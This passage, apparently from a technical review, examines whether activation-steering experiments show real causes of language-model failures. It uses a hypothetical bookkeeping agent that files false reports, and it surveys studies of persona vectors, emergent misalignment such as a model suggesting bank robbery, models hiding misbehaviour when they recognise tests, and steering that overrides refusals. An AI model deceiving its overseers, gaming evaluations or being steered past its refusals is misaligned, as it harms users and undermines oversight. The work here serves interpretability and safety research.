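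A straight line between two points on a loop cuts through the inside. If the days of the week lay on a perfect circle, the midpoint between Tuesday and Friday would be 78 percent of the radius away from the nearest natural point. Adding half the difference between the group averages is enough to reach that midpoint, well within a dose that would be considered modest in a sweep, and adding the full difference lands back on the circle. Naturalness therefore doesn't have to fall steadily as α grows, and the parameter α₊ in the validity formula allows for this.

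Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations from one answer to another, such as from Tuesday to Friday, in 50 steps. They did this along a straight line and along a smooth curve fitted through the average activations. On the curve, probability shifted from Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday to Friday. On the line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbors, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more likely than any single day, which the researchers called teleportation. They then searched for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order, and checked whether the resulting path resembled the curve.

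| Task | Departure from natural outputs, straight | Departure, curved | R² of optimized path with curve | R² of straight path with curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Part of the advantage in the first two columns comes from the design, because the curve passes through the average activation for each intermediate answer. The optimized path is stronger evidence, since the researchers chose it only for its outputs and it still bent toward the curve. However, it matched the curve poorly for ages, and the answers in all four tasks have a known order, which "concealment" lacks.

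A sweep can miss this distortion if it records only one feature of the output. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers until its predictions matched the distribution the numbers came from. They then steered from lists averaging 300 toward lists averaging 700, along either a straight line or a curved path. On the straight line, predictions with the intended average of 500 were spread far too widely, which a dose-response curve for the average alone would not have shown. On the curved path, the spread stayed much closer to the original.

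The evidence is mixed for behaviors closer to safety. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared straight steering with a method that follows a fitted polynomial surface, using two models of up to 4 billion parameters. Curved steering had the larger effect in seven of eight multiple-choice comparisons. In Llama 3.2 1B, it raised the probability of the power-seeking answer by 47 points, compared with 16 for straight steering. On open-ended traits such as humor and rudeness, straight steering won four of eight comparisons and tied one. Raval and colleagues measured distance from the manifold on artificial data, where their method stayed closer when the curvature was high. They don't establish that staying closer to the manifold explains the gains in the language models.

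Another approach corrects the activation after steering. Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model on a billion residual-stream activations from web text. They mix the steered activation half and half with random noise, then use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps, which tends to move the activation back toward the natural distribution. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model, this gave higher scores for three persona traits, including evil, at the same fluency. In separate tests on sentiment, the correction helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation.

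### Keeping the state natural and measuring again

Investigators can use these methods to test whether distortion caused the rise in failure rate by repeating a row of the sweep while keeping the activation natural. If the failure rate no longer rises, the distortion produced the original effect. If it rises as before, distortion is a poor explanation.

The test depends on preserving the push, and a correction that pulls the activation back may also remove it, so the investigators have to measure the projection again after the correction. Suppose they correct the bookkeeping agent's activations at α = 2, where the push is 10 units and false reports rise from 6 to 17 percent. If the corrected activations are still 9 units along the direction and the rate is 7 percent, the distortion was probably responsible for the rise. If they are only 3 units along and the rate is 9 percent, the result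 is uninformative, because the original log-odds line already predicts 9 percent for a push of 3 units.

Researchers also need to apply the correction to unsteered runs that end in a false report. A generative model of web text may treat a rare but genuine state of a bookkeeping agent as an error and replace it with a common one. If the correction eliminates the agent's natural failures too, its effect on the steered failures is not evidence that steering distorted the model's internal state.

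The test is uninformative at α = 4. No natural state lies ten standard deviations out, so correcting the activation either removes much of the steering or leaves the activation abnormal. An effect that appears only at such doses can't pass the test, whatever its cause.

Published results show that steering effects don't always come from distortion. The attention experiment kept nearly all of the steering effect while removing most of the damage, and the corrected persona vectors produced more of the trait at equal fluency. In Raval and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, straight steering usually had the smaller effect, so a straight sweep may understate what a direction can do.

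### What to report at each dose

Investigators can report four quantities with each failure rate: the percentile of the projection among unsteered runs, the activation norm, a distance to natural activations, and the perplexity of the output. The table gives three of them for the bookkeeping agent, assuming as before that its activations have length 100 spread evenly over 2,500 directions, and also that the steering vector is perpendicular to the activation.

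| Coefficient α | Push in standard deviations | Activation norm | Distance to a typical natural activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100.0 | 141.4 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 100.1 | 141.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 100.5 | 141.8 |
| 4 | 10 | 102.0 | 142.8 |
| 8 | 20 | 107.7 | 147.0 |
| 40 | 100 | 223.6 | 244.9 |

The projection is by far the most sensitive of the three measures. But its percentile reaches 100 once the projection exceeds the largest unsteered value and can go no higher, so investigators should also report the number of standard deviations. The projection also does not capture anything off the steered direction, including the unnatural combination of concealment and urgency.

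Adding a steering vector barely changes the activation's norm until the vector is comparable in size to the activation. At α = 4 the norm has risen by 2 percent, which could easily be less than its normal variation between tokens. A typical norm is therefore no evidence that the state is natural, though an unusual norm is a clear warning that it may not be.

Distance to natural activations combines thousands of directions, so a large displacement along one of them changes it little. Between α = 0 and α = 4 the distance rises by about 1 percent, less than the ordinary variation between pairs of activations under these assumptions. Real activations are less evenly spread, which would make the measure more sensitive in directions where they hardly vary. The result also depends on the reference set, and bookkeeping runs are a better choice than web pages. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high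 error from their diffusion model might flag unusual activations, but they haven't tested this. Any such distance can also raise a false alarm, because a displacement is harmless if no later layer responds to it.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, usually the unsteered one, predicts the output's tokens on average. It detects garbled text well but misses text stuck in a loop, because each repetition is easy to predict. It also misses fluent falsehoods, such as the false claims of passed tests in Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' sweep. A harmful answer may have high perplexity just because the unsteered model rarely gives one.

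### When an abnormal state still reveals something real

According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, Wu and others (a different team from the one that steered the five Qwen models) replied to Makelov and colleagues in 2024 that effects outside the natural range can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction between illusory and faithful directions is artificial in their three-unit network, because rotating the hidden layer puts the supposedly illusory direction in the place of the faithful one. They add that this argument is less convincing for a real model, where a similar redescription would have to mix activations from different components.

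Investigators estimate the natural range of activations from a limited sample, so a state outside that range could still occur without steering. If a state appears in none of 2,000 unsteered runs, the usual 95 percent bound still allows it to occur in up to about 0.15 percent of runs. An agent that closes the books for 10,000 companies every night might then enter that state 15 times a night. Incidents are unusual, so their activations may well lie outside the range that investigators measured afterward.

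Mishra and colleagues' own data partly support this position. They compared steering against refusal with forcing seven models to begin their answers to harmful requests with the word "Here". In six of the models, the forced word succeeded 77 to nearly 100 percent of the time, and steering succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time. Llama 3 8B, one of the six, went from 4 percent compliance to 93 percent with the word and 99 percent with steering. In these models, steering correctly indicated that the refusals were fragile, even though it produced internal states that no prompt can produce. The seventh model, which had received extra training against internal attacks, resisted the forced word completely but complied in 91 percent of cases under steering. That shows it could still comply, but one failed attack isn't enough to establish that no prompt could make it do so.

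An effect outside the natural range is good evidence about what the trained weights can do when someone edits the activations, but weak evidence about an incident that involved only text. In Che and Li's result for the unfamiliar-entity feature, only a value beyond the natural range had a clear effect, which is a reason not to assume that an effect outside the range also occurs within it. Such an effect can still suggest where to look for a natural trigger. For the bookkeeping agent, the rise at α = 4 would justify searching for invoices that push the projection unusually high without steering, starting with the ones from the night of the false report.

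## Testing whether the model uses the direction on its own

Steering shows how a model behaves when investigators change its activations along a direction. To test whether the model relies on that direction without steering, they have to use the values the direction takes naturally and measure how much of the failure varies with those values from run to run. Che and Li designed three tests that do this and applied them to a feature that strongly steers a behavior. The feature accounted for only a small part of that behavior.

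### Installation, removal and rescue

The tests pair target inputs, on which the behavior is common, with matched comparison inputs, on which it is rarer. In the main experiments, the target input is a question about a film, song, city or basketball player that the model has learned little about, and the comparison input is the same type of question about one it has learned about. The behavior is declining to answer, which includes saying that the answer is unknown and disputing that the entity exists.

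Let Y(c, Z) be the rate of the behavior on input c when the direction has the value Z. The target input c₁ naturally gives the direction the value Z₁, and the comparison input c₀ gives it Z₀. The natural contrast is the difference in behavior between the two unedited inputs:

Δ = Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)

Installation copies the target's value into a run on the comparison input. Removal copies the comparison's value into a run on the target input. Dividing each effect by the natural contrast gives

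ρ_install = [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ
ρ_remove = [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

Downstream rescue begins with a different edit. The researchers change something at an earlier layer that makes the behavior rarer on the target input, keep that change in place, and restore the direction's natural value at a later layer. If Y_U is the rate with the earlier edit alone and Y_R is the rate after the restoration, then

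ρ_rescue = (Y_R − Y_U) / (Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U)

A value of 1 means that restoring the direction undoes the whole effect of the earlier edit.

The counts for a difference-in-means direction in Llama 3.1 8B, which separates unknown from known entities, show the arithmetic on 400 pairs.

| Run | Declined to answer, of 400 |
|---|---|
| Known entity, unedited | 120 |
| Known entity, unknown entity's value installed | 280 |
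| Unknown entity, unedited | 299 |
| Unknown entity, known entity's value copied in | 287 |
| Unknown entity, earlier layer edited | 249 |
| Unknown entity, earlier layer edited, direction restored | 262 |

The natural contrast is 299 − 120 = 179 answers. Installation adds 160 refusals, so ρ_install is 160/179, or 0.89. Removal takes away 12 refusals, so ρ_remove is 12/179, or 0.07. The earlier edit takes away 50 refusals and the restoration returns 13, so ρ_rescue is 13/50, or 0.26. Che and Li use ρ_install as the strength of the sufficiency claim, and the larger of ρ_remove and ρ_rescue as the strength of the claim that the model uses the direction.

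The bookkeeping investigators have no such pairs of inputs, because the agent fails only some of the time on the same invoices. They can instead pair a failing transcript with a normal one, cut both just before the report, and have the agent write the report 100 times from each. Y is the share of these new reports that are false. The investigators can't count the original reports, because they chose the transcripts by how those reports came out, and a transcript that failed once by chance may rarely fail again.

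### A feature that steers strongly and carries little

The feature for unfamiliar entities comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into many features, few of them active at once. Che and Li first reproduced the published steering result in Gemma 2 2B. They added the feature's direction at about twice the activation norm, from the entity's last token to the end of the prompt. The model then declined to answer 79 percent of questions about unfamiliar entities, up from 33 percent. The rise was at least 42 percentage points for each of the four kinds of entity, which is a very good steering result by the usual standards.

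The published 46-point effect came from steering the feature to about 118, far outside its natural range. On unedited questions, its median value was 4.8 and it never exceeded 31.7. Of the two single-token edits described earlier, the one that set the feature to 15.5, near its 95th percentile, added 1.5 points, and the one that set it to 118 added 12 points. Those 12 points are only about a quarter of the published effect, so much of it seems to depend on also steering the tokens after the entity.

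On 148 matched pairs, installing the feature's value reproduced only 0.12 of the natural contrast, and removing it eliminated only 0.07. For a related feature that is more active for known entities, the corresponding fractions were 0.05 and 0.20. All four intervals include zero. The interval for the 0.12 estimate runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the feature might account for none of the contrast or as much as a third of it, but it is very unlikely to account for most of it.

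An experiment with names supports the same conclusion about the known-entity feature. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used the common name for something, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" for a video game, than when it used a rare name, such as "BFP4F". The common name also raises the feature's value. When the researchers copied the whole activation at the name's token from the common-name question into the rare-name one, accuracy rose by 10.6 points. When they copied only the feature's value, accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The information that improves accuracy is therefore in the activation at that token but outside the feature.

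These small effects could mean that edits within the natural range are too weak to change anything. To check, Che and Li computed a refusal direction from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to answer or refuse. Setting the projection at one token to its average on the "refuse" prompts raised refusals by 29 points on 100 new prompts. Edits within the natural range can therefore change behavior a lot if the model uses the direction.

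### Opposite results in Llama and Gemma

A feature could also fail these tests because it captures familiarity poorly, even if the model represents familiarity well in some other way. Che and Li therefore ran the same tests on difference-in-means directions, which they computed from separate sets of entities. They also tested 147 features that other researchers had linked to subject-verb agreement in a very small model, Pythia 70M.

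| What the researchers edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement features, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

Adding a signal and removing it can have unequal effects because of how a model combines its signals. Suppose a model declines to answer when either of two internal signals is high. Adding one signal is then enough to make it decline, but if both are present, removing one changes nothing. If the model declines only when both signals are high, removing one stops it from declining, and adding one alone has no effect. Llama's results look like the first case, and Gemma's look more like the second.

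The rescue result for Llama doesn't fit as well. If either signal were enough, restoring the direction after the earlier edit should have brought back nearly all of the lost behavior, as installation did on known entities, but it brought back only 0.26. The earlier edit may have disturbed something that the direction can't replace.

The agreement features, which determine whether the model prefers "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The nurses", passed every test, and the researchers tested them on nouns they had not used to select the features. The result still depended on how the researchers wrote the feature values into the model. A second method matched the requested values far more closely, yet installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers read the residual stream, not the autoencoder's features, and the two methods change it in different ways.

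The behaviors tested were declining to answer, grammatical agreement and refusal on instruction, none of which is harmful. The models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and their answers in the pairing tests ran to at most 32 tokens. The results show that a direction can steer a behavior strongly even when the model makes little use of it on its own, but they don't show how often this happens for directions behind blackmail or false reports. In a long agentic task, a model can also build up to a failure over thousands of tokens, so an edit at one token may capture even less of what happens. And the tests need a large natural contrast, which was 28 points in Gemma and 45 in Llama. If a harmful failure is very rare under every condition investigators can construct, the contrast will be too small to divide by.

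### Why removal can miss a real cause

Removing the direction seems the most direct test of whether the model uses it, but a null result can occur even if it does. For example, another signal may be enough to produce the behavior, as in the either-signal arrangement, or the rest of the network may adjust to the edit, which researchers call self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements, such as which sport an athlete plays. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer contributed more to the model's answer. In their example, they edited layer 18, and layer 20 made up for part of the lost contribution. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. On average the compensation was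 only partial, but it was large enough that a layer's direct contribution to the answer poorly predicted the effect of disabling it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation comes from components that already oppose the removed ones in the unedited model. They studied four chat models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal values, through a neutral midpoint, to the values they take for the opposite verdict, and measured what later components contributed at each step. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those opposed the neurons. On this account, removing the neurons only reduces an existing push against the verdict.

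Suppose the concealment direction adds 3 to the log-odds of a false report, and a later component responds by subtracting 2. Removing the direction also removes that response, so the log-odds fall by only 1. This understates the direction's own contribution, but it is the right figure for an investigator asking whether the false report would have happened anyway. A steering sweep also measures the net effect, since strengthening the direction strengthens the later component's response.

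The edit may also be too narrow. In the refusal experiment, removing the direction at one layer and one token lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. Refusal evidently depends on the direction in more than one place, so the single-token edit revealed only a small part of that dependence. The same may be true of the bookkeeping agent. If the direction influences its reasoning over the hundreds of tokens before the report, an edit just before the report would miss that influence.

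### Why removal everywhere can exaggerate one

Deleting a direction at every layer and token causes the opposite problem, because it removes everything the model uses the direction for, including tasks unrelated to the failure. It also sets the projection to zero, a value the model may never reach by itself unless the projection on ordinary inputs is already near zero. If the bookkeeping agent's projection averages 30 in normal runs and 35 in failing ones, with a standard deviation of 2, copying the normal value into a failing run moves the projection by 2.5 standard deviations, while deleting the component moves it by 17.5. Ahmad and colleagues point out that any ablation is a dose, and that setting a component to zero or to its average gives a different dose on every prompt.

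Such an edit can also break the model, as it did in the earlier blackmail experiment with Gemma 3 12B. Even when the text stays readable, a large drop in the behavior shows that it depends on the direction somewhere, but not that the difference between failing and normal runs passes through that direction.

A better removal test replaces the value along the direction with the value from a matched normal run, at every token where the two groups of runs differ, and repeats this with random directions. The investigators should also run a rescue, because removal can miss a redundant cause that a rescue may detect.

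### The natural-dose prediction

Investigators who have already run a sweep can get a rough answer without any new edits, by the method behind the earlier estimates for cheating and harmful assistance in Qwen. They take the slope from the sweep, multiply it by the gap in projection that occurs naturally, and compare the result with the difference in failure rates that occurs naturally. If p(z) is the failure rate at a dose of z standard deviations, the slope per standard deviation is

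β = [logit p(z) − logit p(0)] / z

where logit p is the log-odds of p. If failing runs lie g standard deviations above normal runs along the direction, the predicted log-odds at the failing runs' typical value are logit p(0) + βg.

Suppose an agent fails in 0.01 percent of unsteered runs and in 30 percent of runs steered by 8 standard deviations. The log-odds of failure rise from −9.21 to −0.85, a slope of 1.05 per standard deviation. If failing runs lie 2 standard deviations above normal ones, the predicted log-odds at that slope are −7.12, a failure rate of 0.08 percent. Moving the direction to its value in failing runs therefore makes failure eight times as likely but still rare, so most of what distinguishes failing runs must be something other than this direction.

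The rise from 0.01 to 30 percent would look like overwhelming evidence on a chart. Researchers probably wouldn't measure the 0.08 percent directly, since the usual power calculation gives about 14,000 runs per dose to distinguish it from 0.01 percent.

Suppose the investigators rebuild the incident, measure the agent's failure rate, and find that activations along the direction are 2 standard deviations higher than on ordinary nights. The direction then accounts for 2.09 of the difference in the log-odds of failure between the rebuilt incident and ordinary nights. How much remains unexplained depends on the failure rate they measured.

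| Failure rate in the rebuilt incident | Gap in log-odds from 0.01% | Share the direction covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 91% |
| 1% | 4.62 | 45% |
| 5% | 6.27 | 33% |
| 30% | 8.36 | 25% |

With the same sweep and the same projection gap, the direction can thus account for nearly all of the rise in failures or only a quarter of it. The share also depends on whether it is measured in log-odds or percentage points. If the model fails 5 percent of the time in the rebuilt incident, the direction accounts for a third of the gap in log-odds but only 0.07 of the 4.99 percentage points. Investigators should report the two rates themselves, 0.08 percent and 5 percent.

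In the invented sweep of the bookkeeping agent, steering by the full gap between failing and normal runs (α = 1) raised false reports only from 6 to 9 percent. That gap is 2.5 standard deviations, so if the projections in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, an unsteered run at the failing runs' average should end in a false report about 59 percent of the time. Steering reproduces very little of that increase. Perhaps a skipped check raises both the projection and the risk. Or the agent may already have decided on the false report in its written reasoning, so that the projection reflects the decision without contributing to it.

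The prediction also works on the published data for the unknown-entity feature. Steering moved the feature by about 113 units and raised the log-odds of declining by 2.03, or 0.018 per unit. In the 148 pairs, the feature averages 4.6 units higher for unknown entities than for known ones. This predicts an increase of 0.08 in log-odds, enough to raise the rate of declining from 30 to 32 percent. The actual rate for unknown entities was 58 percent. When Che and Li installed the natural values, the rate rose by 3.4 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 9.5, which roughly matches the crude prediction. The published steering curve and a few hundred recorded activations would have been enough to show that the feature was unlikely to explain the behavior.

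The prediction assumes that the log-odds rise in a straight line from zero to the steered dose. If a dormant pathway produces the effect at high doses, the slope within the natural range is smaller than the average and the prediction is too high. If the response saturates, the slope near zero is steeper than the average and the prediction is too low. In the example with a baseline of 0.01 percent, doubling the slope over the first 2 standard deviations would raise the predicted rate from 0.08 to 0.65 percent.

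Ahmad and colleagues give some reason to expect a linear response within the natural range. They fitted lines to the contributions of later components at three doses and then tested two doses in between. The lines predicted the new measurements with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range. The responses saturated beyond the natural range. These results are moderate support for linearity in other behaviors, because the task was a true-or-false verdict and, as they note, the in-between doses show only that the response is smooth. Investigators can also check their own curve. In the example, a straight line predicts 0.65 percent at 4 standard deviations and 5 percent at 6, and about a thousand runs at each dose would reveal a serious departure.

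### Projection gaps that did not predict behavior

A direction can track a concept closely without the model's behavior depending on it. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) studied an effect from behavioral economics in which people tend to take more risk after an open loss, such as a fall in the price of a share they still hold, than after a settled one. The researchers gave Gemma 3 4B scenarios that described an earlier gain or loss as either open or settled, then asked it to choose a wager and a level of risk.

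The direction is a difference in means, computed at layer 18 from 756 matched pairs of prompts. The settled version had the higher projection 91 percent of the time on new pairs of the same type and 81 percent of the time on prompts that asked for a wager. The association claim therefore held on new inputs.

Across all prompts, the projection also seemed to predict the wager, with bets 84 Swiss francs larger for each standard deviation increase. After the researchers controlled for prompt features such as the scenario's subject and the size of the amount, this fell to 5 francs, which is well within the noise. They then compared each settled prompt with its open twin. The gap in projection was almost uncorrelated with the gap in behavior (0.07 for wagers and 0.00 for risk levels). With at most 324 pairs, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.06 or more, so the results rule out a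 strong relationship but not a weak one. In Anthropic's emotion study, by contrast, the effects of steering tracked the natural correlations, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two.

Steering had no reliable effect either. At every coefficient, from −50 to 150, the average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs and the median change was zero. Steering toward "open" raised the average wager about as much as steering toward "settled", so the rise looks like a general disturbance. If the researchers measured the projections along the same unit vector they steered with, the largest coefficient was about the size of the natural gap between twin prompts, which averaged 137 on the wager prompts. The null result would then apply to doses that occur naturally, where it is the strongest evidence that the model doesn't use the direction.

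Walsh and Barkett acknowledge that they tested one model and one layer and steered only the final token, and they report no intervals for the steering effects. It is quite possible that they missed an effect at other tokens, since editing every token made a difference to refusal. The within-pair comparison still takes little work, and the bookkeeping investigators could copy it. If the agent's projection is higher on one set of invoices than on a nearly identical one, it should also make false reports more often on that set.

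### How much proof a causal claim needs

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call for a stricter standard for causal claims. They sort claims by the three levels that Judea Pearl distinguished: association (what goes together), intervention (what happens after a change) and counterfactual (what would have happened in one particular case). Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at the next. A vector that reliably moves a model toward refusal is, in their terms, a handle for controlling refusal. The claim that the model represents refusal is stronger, because it means the vector corresponds to a variable in the model's own computation. To support that claim, they would want the vector to work on new kinds of input, affect little else, and combine predictably with other edits.

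Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute the mismatch to immature terminology, not to unreliable findings. The count depends on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers often use loosely.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a norm from econometrics. Anyone who makes a causal claim should list the assumptions under which the evidence supports it, test at least one, and say how the conclusion changes if the assumptions fail. They write that "Validation is not identification", meaning that an edit may change the behavior as expected without showing that the proposed mechanism is responsible. None of the 30 papers in their larger audit had a section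 on such assumptions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the coders read only abstracts and basic details, and such a section would normally be in the body of a paper. In a smaller audit, one coder searched the main text of ten papers and also found no such section.

The natural-dose prediction relies on several assumptions, including that log-odds change linearly with dose, that the projection gap is measured on fresh runs at the steered layer and tokens, and that the push affects later layers much as a natural difference would. Extra doses test linearity, and installation tests whether the push acts like a natural difference.

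The reply is that many users of steering don't need to know the mechanism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, describes giving up the goal of complete reverse-engineering in favor of methods that succeed on concrete safety tasks. It recommends trying the simplest methods first and lists steering among them. The leading example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had dropped to 0 percent, partly because it was better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

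That example requires somewhat more than evidence that the vector influences the model's behavior. An auditor who takes the 8 percent as the model's hidden rate of misbehavior assumes that the vector removed the awareness and did little else. Comparison directions can test part of that assumption. Joshi and colleagues object more generally that success on one set of tasks carries over to others only if the method has found something the tasks share.

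The pragmatic position is strongest when someone wants to add a control and can measure the result. Steering with the unknown-entity feature can raise the rate at which Gemma declines questions about unfamiliar entities by 46 points, whether or not the model uses the feature on its own. But removing the feature to make Gemma decline fewer of these questions would eliminate 7 percent of the natural contrast, by Che and Li's estimate.

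## Failures whose cause is known, and failures found in deployment

Researchers who deliberately train a model to misbehave can partly check an explanation of the failure against its true cause, which nobody can do when a model misbehaves unexpectedly. They know that the training caused the failure, and they still have the version of the model from before it. They can therefore measure how far the training moved the model along a direction identified by steering, and test how much of the new behavior that movement explains.

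Suppose the bookkeeping company trains a copy of its agent on examples of dishonest accounting, and false reports on the same invoices rise from 6 to 40 percent, while the average activation before the report moves 4 units along the concealment direction. The sweep fits a straight line in log-odds, on which a push of 4 units raises the rate from 6 to only about 10 percent, and reaching 40 percent would take about 18 units. The training must then have raised the rate mostly through something other than this shift, even though steering along the direction can raise the rate above 50 percent.

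### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automated the search for directions behind character traits. Its pipeline takes the name and description of a trait, such as "evil", and generates prompts that elicit opposite behaviors. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on responses that show the trait and on responses that don't. The experiments used two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

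They checked each vector by steering. Adding the "evil" vector made the model talk about unethical acts, and adding the "hallucination" vector made it invent facts. Anthropic concludes that injecting the vectors causally affects the character the model shows. This claim is careful because it covers only injected vectors. Bas and Novak later used the same method in their sweep of fifty behaviors and found that the separation between examples with and without a trait did not predict how well steering worked (a correlation of −0.045).

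The more informative experiments involve training. The researchers built datasets that give a model bad traits. One, made of mistaken answers to math questions, made models more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination. By measuring how strongly training data activated a persona vector, they could predict fairly well which datasets would produce which traits. They then trained separate models on the highest-scoring, lowest-scoring and randomly chosen samples from a large collection of real conversations. The high-scoring samples produced more of the trait than random ones, and the low-scoring samples usually produced less. The pattern held even after they removed samples that openly showed the trait.

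Here the dose is the training data rather than steering, so the result is better evidence than a steering sweep about where a trait comes from. But it shares a weakness with Hill's smoking data, because samples chosen for a high projection may differ from the others in many ways, any of which could produce the trait.

Anthropic also reversed the changes by subtracting the vector after training, but this made the model less capable. Adding the vector only during training limited the changes with little or no loss of ability. Anthropic's explanation is that the added vector already supplies the adjustment needed to fit the data, so the model no longer needs to make it. The result shows that the vector can substitute for what training does. It suggests, but doesn't establish, that training normally moves the model along the vector, because any push that makes the bad data easier to predict would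 reduce the need for every other change, including one that training would otherwise have made. To show that training uses the vector, researchers also need to measure how far ordinary training moves the model along it.

### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

In emergent misalignment, training a model on bad examples in one narrow area makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training models to write insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in GPT-4o by training it on incorrect answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When a user asked for quick ways to get money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct answers in the same areas didn't become misaligned.

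The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations before and after training. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, steered the original model with each at 0.4 times the typical activation norm, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05 and chose the highest at which no more than 10 percent of outputs were incoherent. They then ran the same sweep with negative strengths on the misaligned models. Ten features remained after both sweeps. With the norm and spread invented for the bookkeeping agent, a strength of 0.4 would be 20 standard deviations, so these strengths are probably far larger than any change the training produced.

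The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the work, reports that misalignment rose with steering strength. Steering in the opposite direction almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. The researchers acknowledge that steering can feel like a "blunt instrument", since strengths high enough to cause misalignment sometimes make responses incoherent or end them abruptly.

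OpenAI concludes that the feature "plays a causal role in misaligned behavior", and the steering results support the claim that it influences this behavior. The suggestion that emergent misalignment works by strengthening a misaligned persona concerns how the behavior originates, and the best evidence for it comes from training. When the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature, its prediction error fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. Training reduces prediction error, so training on bad advice would tend to move the model along this direction. The feature's activity also rose when only 5 percent of the data was bad, while measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the data was bad for health advice and 75 percent for code.

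However, steering with the feature didn't reproduce all the effects of the training. It made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, and no single feature matched the mix of bad behaviors in any of the trained models.

Wang and colleagues also found misaligned answers that this feature doesn't seem to explain, in versions of GPT-4o trained on text written by people, some of it harmless. A model trained on ordinary Python functions gave misaligned answers 2 percent of the time and incoherent ones 8 percent. The toxic persona feature was not very active in models trained on such data, and the researchers think a different effect is responsible. An investigator might have only the Python-trained model's bad answers and a sweep with the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o. The investigator would see misalignment rise with the dose and could easily blame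 the wrong cause.

Steering against misalignment can also be misleading about its cause. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used the same approach to find features whose activity had fallen during training. One of them is most active where the assistant's reply begins. Restoring it, at 0.4 times the median activation norm, brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 percent in all the misaligned models. But subtracting many of the best repairing features from the original model produced little misalignment. Weakening an assistant feature may therefore not be enough to cause misalignment, even when strengthening that feature removes it.

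### What 2026 work confirmed and revised

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good answers in the same field, to exclude changes due to the field alone. They then steered each well-behaved model with about 30 selected features. The table lists the highest misalignment rate from any one feature with at most 10 percent of answers incoherent, alongside the rates that training produced in three fields.

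| Model | Best feature, by steering | Steered rate | Rate after bad training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 25–35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% | 17–28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% | 23–27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 21–27% |

These results confirm that a single feature can cause misalignment in an otherwise well-behaved model. For comparison, the researchers steered with 50 features per model, chosen at random from those that training had increased most. The random features' highest misalignment rates averaged 0.2 percent or less, compared with 2 to 5 percent for the selected features. This is a harder test than comparing against random directions, because the bad training had also changed the random features.

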